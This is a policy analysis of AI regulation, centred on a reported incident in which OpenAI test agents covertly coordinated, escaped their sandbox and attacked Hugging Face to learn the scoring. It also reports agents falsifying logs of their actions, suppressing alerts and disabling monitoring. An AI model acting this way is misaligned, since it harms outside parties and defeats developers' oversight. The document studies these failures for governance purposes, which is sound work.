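OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

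The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the hidden data but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and joined the attack anyway, while others declined.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation had limits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They analysed about 1,300 long transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine what had happened earlier, during training, so their account of that period relies on what OpenAI said.

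The earlier events matter most for rules based on release. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this at the time. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders responsible did not know about the board or grasp its importance, so the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had made another board.

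The first note and the attack were 60 days apart, and no release was planned during that time. More testing might not have helped, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The models also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' hacking ability accurately. OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffold could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made both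 checks, but they suggest that the version under test put the public at greater risk than a released one would have.

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures. Other companies may have had failures they didn't disclose, because no law required them to tell the public.

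### The lawsuit and the EU's inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

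Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

The two sides disagree even on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led it to discover the connection, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

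The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Those laws don't depend on a release, so the state can argue that the testing itself endangered the public. But the case began four months after the attack, and a court still has to decide it.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" the experimental model, while OpenAI describes it as internal-only. Under a law that imposes its main duties at release, whether those duties applied to the model would depend on which description was right.

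The EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or the date could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

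European politicians disagree about whether the existing law is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's work on technology, considers the AI Act adequate for the risks from autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament think the incidents have exposed gaps.

### Does the AI Act cover an unreleased model?

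Three provisions of the AI Act exempt research, each in a slightly different way:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.
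- Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market.

On a narrow reading of these provisions, the July incident falls outside the act. OpenAI was training and testing a research model that it had not placed on the market, so the model did not yet meet the definition. OpenAI was also not its provider, because the act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Stanciuc reports that legal experts raised similar doubts in October, because both companies' incidents happened during testing.

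The act can also be read more broadly, because some of its duties apply before release. These include early notification and managing systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin at pre-training. The act's exemption for internal use also does not cover models with systemic risk. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

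The two readings can partly be reconciled if the act is read as requiring a company that plans to sell a model to notify the Commission early and, once the model is on sale, to show that it had managed the risks since pre-training. That would give the early duties a purpose without extending the act to every experiment. But it would not cover a model that the company never intended to sell, which is how OpenAI describes the main model in the July incident.

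The narrow reading fits the act's wording better for a model in training or under test. The Commission's guidelines support the broader reading, but they cannot change a definition in the act. The narrow reading is less convincing for a model that staff use every day to write a company's software, because that is ordinary work, not research or prototyping. Article 2(6) would not help the company much either, since the model would have a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one. But the company could still argue that it was not a provider if it had never placed the model on the market.

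The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't bring the July incident back under the act. The act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

The Commission may be able to avoid the hardest question, because one of the models involved may already have been on the market. OpenAI says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In July it distinguished Sol from a more capable "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on sale. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess its systemic risk, and the exemptions for work before a model goes on the market would no longer apply to Sol.

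The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a product on the EU market, the Commission could treat the two as one model that was already on the market. OpenAI's August account does not identify the research model's pre-training run.

### What SB 53 requires for internal use

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), unlike the AI Act, has explicit rules on internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights and how they review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", though the law does not define "extensively".

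The company must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. The office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may therefore learn about a case E model that the public never hears of.

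These summaries could warn officials early, but only of risks that the company has recognised. A summary from OpenAI in June 2026 would probably not have mentioned the message board, since the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed. The law also leaves unclear whether training and testing count as "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the duty to send summaries covers only internal use. A company could argue that an agent under evaluation was still in development rather than in use.

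SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents, of which it recognises four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Does it fit the break-in at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion |
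| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit flawed software. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had falsified parts of those records in about 7% of the transcripts the group evaluated. The state could argue that this deception fell outside the test's purpose. It would still have to show that the deception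 revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that all the falsification was small in scale.

The definition of catastrophic risk describes what happened in July. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, but only where a single incident could cause harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic. An agent that breaks into another company and does modest damage can therefore fall outside the reporting duty, even though it has shown it could do worse. Ziosi and co-authors conclude that California still needs to make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents.

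For a case E model, the main duties compare as follows:

| What the developer does | AI Act, narrow reading | AI Act, broader reading | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains or tests the model | Early notification at most | Must manage systemic risk from pre-training onwards | Framework must cover the security of unreleased weights; unclear whether this counts as internal use |
| Lets staff use the model for daily work | No provider duties if the model never goes on the market | Must manage systemic risk | Framework must cover internal use; summaries of risk assessments go to the state |

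### What companies have changed

After the incident, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and paused some reinforcement learning. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever training or evaluation gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI can reverse them. According to Boone, Bonta notes in the suit that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

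Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Most laws do not require a pause before internal use. Such a delay would not have prevented the July incident, which began in training and continued in an evaluation.

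Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies did keep their most capable models internal, duties that apply at release would never cover those models, so a company that held a model back out of caution would owe the public less information about it than if it had sold the model.

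### Would earlier rules burden ordinary research?

One objection is that research consists largely of trying things that may not work. If every experimental training run needed a risk assessment, researchers would spend much of their time on paperwork, and universities and small companies would find this hardest to afford. The AI Act's recitals cite respect for the freedom of science as a reason for exempting research.

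A law that required every safeguard of a finished product during testing could also hinder safety research. Evaluators have to turn off the safeguards that make a model refuse to find out how dangerous it is, and leaving them on would understate what the model could do. But evaluators can monitor the agents and isolate the computers the agents use without making the test easier or harder. OpenAI's failure in July was mainly one of monitoring and isolation, and a law could require both while leaving researchers free to turn off refusals.

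The burden also depends on which research the rule covers. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement covers only highly capable models with access to tools. A legal duty with the same scope would not affect a university group that fine-tunes a small model, or much of the work at a large company. It would still be expensive for the few developers it covered. OpenAI says its changes took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research at significant cost, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. But Hugging Face also bore some of the cost of the experiment, and it had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

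Reporting would cost much less than new safeguards. At present, a company that admits to an incident exposes itself to lawsuits and inquiries that it might avoid by saying nothing. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Requiring every frontier developer to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent, though it would not help when staff failed to recognise an incident.

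Such a reporting duty would need a lower threshold than death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, but one high enough that officials don't receive a report every time an agent tries a forbidden command. It could apply when an agent reaches a network or computer that its developer had closed to it, even if no one is harmed. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

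## How can testing keep up with a model that keeps changing?

Regulators could keep regulating the model itself and have its developer test it more often. The EU has already written this into the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups that drafted its safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk.

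### Light tests and full assessments

The Code has two levels of testing. At the first level, the provider runs "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, including development. These can be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's detailed evaluation standards. The provider decides what triggers them, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more inference compute or new tools. It has to justify its choice in its safety framework, which the AI Office can read in full.

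In a full assessment, the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The provider must do this assessment before it first puts the model on the market and record its reasoning in a Model Report.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must repeat the assessment and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further post-training, extra tools, more inference compute, new uses, serious incidents and near misses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the provider must also list the foreseeable circumstances in which its reasoning, including the safety margins, would stop being valid.

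The Code therefore covers some changes that compute thresholds do not. In case D, a provider that gives its own model a debugger or a thousand times more inference compute has to consider whether its last report still holds.

If a deliberate change triggers an update to the report, the provider must finish the full assessment before it releases the change. For other triggers, it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed.

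### Daily updates under the Code

Suppose the coding assistant in case B runs on a model with systemic risk. Every daily update is a deliberate change. A full assessment can take weeks, so the provider could not keep updating daily if every update needed one. It will therefore treat most updates as too small to undermine its case.

Small updates could still add up, but the Code deals with this better than most of the rules examined so far. Its test is whether the case in the last report still holds, so the natural comparison is with the model described in that report, not yesterday's version. In the running example, the assistant starts by refusing 98% of dangerous requests and loses 0.1 percentage points a day, so after a month it refuses 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need to try about 600 requests on each version.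 Detecting the smaller drop after a week would take about 7,300 on each. An automatic test could handle either number.

Whether anyone notices the change depends on what the provider chose to measure and when. A light test that covered only biological weapons would not show that the assistant had become more likely to write malware. The six-monthly report could catch what such tests miss, but by then the assistant would refuse only about 80% of dangerous requests. The report also covers only a provider's most capable models, so an older model could drift for longer.

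Another problem with testing a model that learns from its users is that it might learn from the tests. The Code partly addresses this. It requires providers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, and bars providers from training on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without consent. In case B the provider would have to recognise the evaluators' traffic and keep it out of the daily updates. That is simple if evaluators use registered accounts, but then the provider knows who is testing.

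Industry's main objection to periodic reports is that they take work even when little has changed. CERRE raised the same concern when it suggested a periodic check on high-risk systems. The Code's exemptions address much of this concern, and a provider can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

A heavier testing burden could also discourage manufacturers from updating their AI. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on EU device law, reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose AI never changes. These devices are easier to test, but patients may get an outdated product.

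### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Developers have used similar triggers in their own safety frameworks. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

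OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It covered updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered changes in how OpenAI offered a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant that earlier reports no longer applied.

For case B, the time limits matter much more than the multiples of compute. The model in the earlier example took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 2 × 10^23 a month for updates. Unless the updates were unusually efficient, the model would take almost ten years to reach four times its original compute. A six-month limit would be reached 19 times before then.

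Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced those early versions, which shows how easily a company can change such a promise. California's SB 53 would require a company to explain why it loosened a trigger but would not forbid the change.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have been working on this problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that changes a device generally has to apply again. To avoid repeat applications for AI, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, which lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes along with the device. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued a further version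 in August 2025.

A plan has three parts, which *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, sets out:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer may make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will make and test each change, with criteria for acceptance fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

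Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the guiding principles, adds that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the performance each change must reach and how the manufacturer will inform users.

Fibresolve, for example, is software that examines a chest CT scan to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from some 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. Its maker, IMVARIA, then built a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software uses the first version.

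*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Of these patients, 83 had the disease.

| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease that the software identifies | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
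| Specificity: share of patients without it that the software rules out | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol had specified that version 2 would fail if the data left a real chance that it was more than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Both intervals stay well above −10, so version 2 passed. It gave only three more correct answers among the patients with the disease and three more among the rest, an improvement that could be due to chance. The study's authors include IMVARIA staff. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how either version performs on patients today.

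The plan's most useful feature for a changing model is that it requires every new version's sensitivity to stay within ten points of that of the version the FDA authorised. If each version were compared with the previous one instead, sensitivity could fall by nearly 20 points in two updates, unless it hit the separate minimum first.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Dabek and colleagues could not say why more manufacturers didn't use the plans.

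None of the 43 plans appears to let a device learn while doctors use it, although the SAGES white paper presents the plans as suitable for companies whose products learn continuously. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and that even a change within an approved plan needs controlled validation first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The medical precedent therefore covers planned new versions, like Fibresolve's, but not learning during use.

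Europe has even less experience. The AI Act exempts changes to a high-risk system from a new assessment if the provider planned them at the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act doesn't say how detailed the plan must be. A proposed reform of EU medical device law would add American-style plans, but only for changes that the manufacturer could foresee when it applied. Makers of the most novel devices often can't predict how their devices will change.

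### The UK's recommendations

The UK may go further. In September 2026 a commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommended monitoring AI devices continuously throughout their working lives instead of approving them once. It also proposed staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the regulator would authorise it more fully once it had proved safe in practice.

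The commission doubted that approval before sale could cope with devices that adapt. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes it as saying that, as more of these devices appear, identifying and checking their changes in advance will become "more difficult and impractical" under current rules. The commission still wanted the MHRA to have clear ways to authorise changes before they happen.

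The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). So far it has set out only the first steps for each, so there is no evidence yet of how well staged authorisation works.

### Would change plans work for general-purpose models?

Fibresolve answers one question, and doctors can check the answer. Surgeons had taken lung tissue from almost 95% of the patients in the study, so the researchers could be fairly sure who had the disease. A general-purpose model writes code, summarises contracts and gives medical advice, so no single number shows whether a new version is as good as the old one.

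A provider could still write a plan for a few chosen properties. In case B it might look like this:

- **Changes:** daily updates from programmers' acceptances and rejections, with no new tools or sources of data.
- **Protocol:** before each release, the assistant's refusal rate must be no more than two points below that of the version evaluators tested, and its success rate on hacking tasks no more than two points above.
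- **Impact:** an account of what could go wrong if users reward the assistant for giving way.

A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know that a model's hacking ability has not risen. This is harder to establish than that an ability has not fallen, which is what a medical device maker has to show, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt or tool.

Under this plan, the assistant would reach its limit on refusals after 20 days, and the provider would then have to correct the training or carry out a full assessment. That is better than waiting six months. But the plan catches only changes in behavior that the provider tests for, and OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

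Testing a new version every day would also make the tests less reliable. Suppose a version that is just bad enough to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A manufacturer that submits one new version a year will rarely benefit from that luck. A provider that tries 20 such versions in 20 days has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the results are independent of each other. The provider could avoid this by setting a stricter standard for each test or using fresh questions, but both cost more.

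Change plans suit narrow products better, even when the underlying model is general. The software company in case A sells a tool for insurers, so it could promise in advance that after any retraining, similar applicants from different ethnic groups would still get similar quotes. Staged authorisation may suit general-purpose models better than a full change plan, because a regulator can limit the number of users without defining one specific purpose, though it would work only for models that the provider hosts.

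### Which changes could a provider plan?

The 2026 taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues also shows which kinds of change a developer could specify beforehand. The last column applies the taxonomy to the five cases.

| Kind of change | Example | Can the provider plan it in advance? | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a fixed schedule | Retraining every month | Yes | Case B, going by its timetable |
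| Additions from a fixed list | Learning a set series of new tasks | Yes | None of the five |
| Stored text under version control | Standing instructions, a library the model searches | Yes | Case C, if someone controls the versions |
| Unplanned lasting change | An emergency patch, one-off fine-tuning | No, so each may need its own checks | Case A, from the provider's side |
| Open-ended learning from a stream of data | Continuous updates with no set end | No, so it needs closer monitoring and logging | Case B, going by its content |
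| Temporary change | A user's prompt, extra inference compute | Rarely needs a plan, but someone should check that the system resets | Case D, for extra inference compute |

Case B appears twice because the provider knows when it will update the model but not what users will teach it. A regulator would learn very little from a plan that described only the timetable. For case B to truly belong in the first row, the provider would have to limit what each update can change, for example by fixing the reward and rejecting any version that fails the protocol.

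Agent memory is also hard to classify. A company can plan its updates if it reviews its agents' notes and publishes a new set each month, but not if an agent rewrites its notes after every task. The taxonomy lists lasting adaptation without weight changes among the field's open problems.

How long a change lasts is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Extra inference compute affects only the answer being produced, but it can improve that answer as much as a large amount of training would.

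### Setting a limit on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a model may move from the state in which evaluators tested it, with automatic re-testing if it goes too far. For any property that a test can score, such a limit has a simple form:

|m(θₜ) − m(θ₀)| ≤ δ

Here θ₀ stands for the tested weights, θₜ for the weights in use now, *m* for the test score and δ for the largest change allowed. The hard part is choosing *m* and δ. A provider could instead measure the distance between the two sets of weights, which needs no test questions but predicts behaviour poorly. A brief fine-tuning run on insecure code, for example, made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects.

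AEGIS, a research system for managing updates to medical AI, uses a limit of this kind. In one trial, Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. Later versions had to stay above a minimum of 66% and within 1.5 points of the first version. One retrained version scored 70.2%, which was above the minimum but 2.1 points below the first version, so the system sent it to clinicians for review.

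AEGIS also scores how far incoming patients differ from earlier ones by comparing the distributions of 34 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results. When the researchers gave it batches of 500 or more patients from a different hospital, it flagged every batch, and it raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital. Because the score covers only the input data, it would miss a change in how those measurements relate to the disease.

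The trial shows that a drift limit can work for a model with one task and a known right answer. Its thresholds were illustrative, and the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the data to see how the system would respond. They point out that neither American nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. For a general-purpose model, nobody has agreed on which properties to track or what limits to set.

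### Logs, identifiers and rollback

An update log would record what data went into each update, how the provider scored that data, when the new weights went into service and how they performed in tests. This is ordinary software engineering, and medical regulators already expect version control and a traceable record of changes. The Code gives a good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong, since the information that explains an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider hears of it. The Code requires a changelog for each new Model Report, which is much less than a log of every update.

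A log records the data a model learned from, but not how that data changed the model's behavior. If the assistant in case B starts helping with malware in June, investigators could find the updates released in May, each based on the reactions of thousands of programmers. Working out which of those reactions led to the change is still a research problem. The log would also contain users' code, so the provider would have to limit who could read it and how long it was kept.

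Version identifiers would let an investigator match a harmful answer to the weights that produced it. They are easy to provide, and Anthropic already gives each snapshot its own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative objects that a continually learning model has no natural boundary between versions. This is true of weights that change during use, but a provider that retrains daily could number each release. For an agent with memory, the identifier would also have to cover the notes and scaffold.

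A regulator could measure how long a company takes to roll back a model, or restore an earlier version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o. A company that can train a trillion-parameter model can afford to keep every version. Each copy takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a year of daily copies would need about 730 terabytes.

Keeping a copy of an earlier version doesn't guarantee that it is safe to restore. Under AEGIS, the new and released versions are assessed separately because both can fail at once. In the sepsis trial, badly corrupted data cut the new version's sensitivity to 42.8%, and the released version also failed on the same data. A provider in that position would have to restrict or withdraw the service.

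### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's most ambitious suggestion is for evaluators to look inside the model. They would check whether the internal features that produce refusals are still there and still connected to the model's answers, rather than only testing whether it still refuses dangerous requests. The Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes still reach the wheels while the engine is rebuilding itself.

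Checking a model's internal features could be faster than testing its behaviour. If researchers had found 50 features that together produce refusals, a provider could examine them after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. The check might also give earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model failed many tests.

OpenAI's researchers linked a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o to misbehaviour, which suggests that parts of this are possible. But they were comparing a few versions of one model and already knew which had gone wrong. Current methods describe a model at one moment, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says no mature method exists for tracking a mechanism as a model keeps learning. The features could move or split as the weights change. A check on the original 50 might then show a failure when refusals still worked, or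 miss a new way around them.

A related proposal is to design the model so that the parts responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while other parts learn. The provider could then confirm in seconds that the fixed weights had not changed. Low-rank adaptation already freezes the original weights, but the model's behaviour can still change because the added weights can alter how the model uses the frozen ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not consider this proposal fully developed either, so for now a regulator would have to rely on repeated tests of behaviour.

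## What if rules applied to the company, the service or the agent?

Even if a model is tested more often, officials must still decide which version counts and how much change is too much. They could avoid some of those decisions by regulating something other than the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares frontier AI rules, finds that the rules mostly agree on duties such as risk assessment and transparency but differ on what to govern. The main alternatives to the model are the company that develops it, the service that runs it, and the systems and agents that people build with it. Lawmakers can also require companies to report incidents and pay for harm, whatever stage a model has reached.

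### Duties on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They compared drugs with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and American law regulates many financial companies as institutions. A company that hosts a model and keeps altering it is more like a bank than a drugmaker.

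Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount, or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

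Applying rules to the company leaves open what its duties would be. A light version would have the company disclose its riskiest activities and how it tests its models. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspections. Any of these could cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as poor protection of a secret training method, or a capable agent working with a weaker model that knows about biological weapons.

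Under this approach, nobody would have to decide whether the coding assistant in case B had become a new model. Its provider would report at regular intervals on the tests it had run and on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the systems it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions made between reports. The same duty would apply in case E, because the duty doesn't depend on a release.

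However, a company can report only the problems it has found. If the assistant's refusal rate fell by 0.1 percentage points a day, it would drop from 98% to about 89% in three months. A provider that never measured refusals could truthfully report no problem, though its list of tests would at least show officials that it had not measured them.

A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that American banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The attempt would probably be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

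They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies that spend little. If such models became common, they write, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

Wilf-Townsend raises a different objection, that rules about how a company behaved while developing a model may lose much of their effect if users can significantly change the model after its release. This objection is serious for a law that covers only early development, but weaker against regular reporting, which would also cover models the company still hosts. In case B, users supply the feedback, but the provider makes every update and can test it. The objection is strongest when customers hold the weights or, as in case C, keep the agent's notes on their own computers. Even then, the law could regulate how far a developer lets others change its model, a possibility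 Wilf-Townsend also mentions.

### How far SB 53 already goes

California's law applies partly to the company. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue, and several of them apply even when the developer isn't releasing anything. The law also protects employees who report dangers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

A company comes under SB 53 only through a model above the compute threshold, and it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. In a proposal published before the law passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. Their spending test would also cover a heavily funded developer with few sales, which California's revenue test exempts from the heavier duties.

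Legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and instead required a state department to recommend changes each year. The legislature therefore has to update the definition itself whenever changes in technology make it outdated.

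Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.1% of its research budget.

The US government has been considering another kind of enforcer, a self-regulatory organisation. Under a 2026 proposal in Lawfare, its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. The organisation would enforce them, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. The proposal relies on careful design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervisor to address these risks. The design would be especially important because there are so few frontier developers that the companies writing the rules would be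 almost the same as those following them.

### Duties on the service

A service rule would apply to anyone who runs models for others, whether a developer selling access to its own model or a cloud company hosting someone else's. The provider would check who its customers are, watch for misuse and control how much inference compute each customer gets. A government agency would inspect the provider's records, much as financial regulators examine banks' anti-money-laundering checks.

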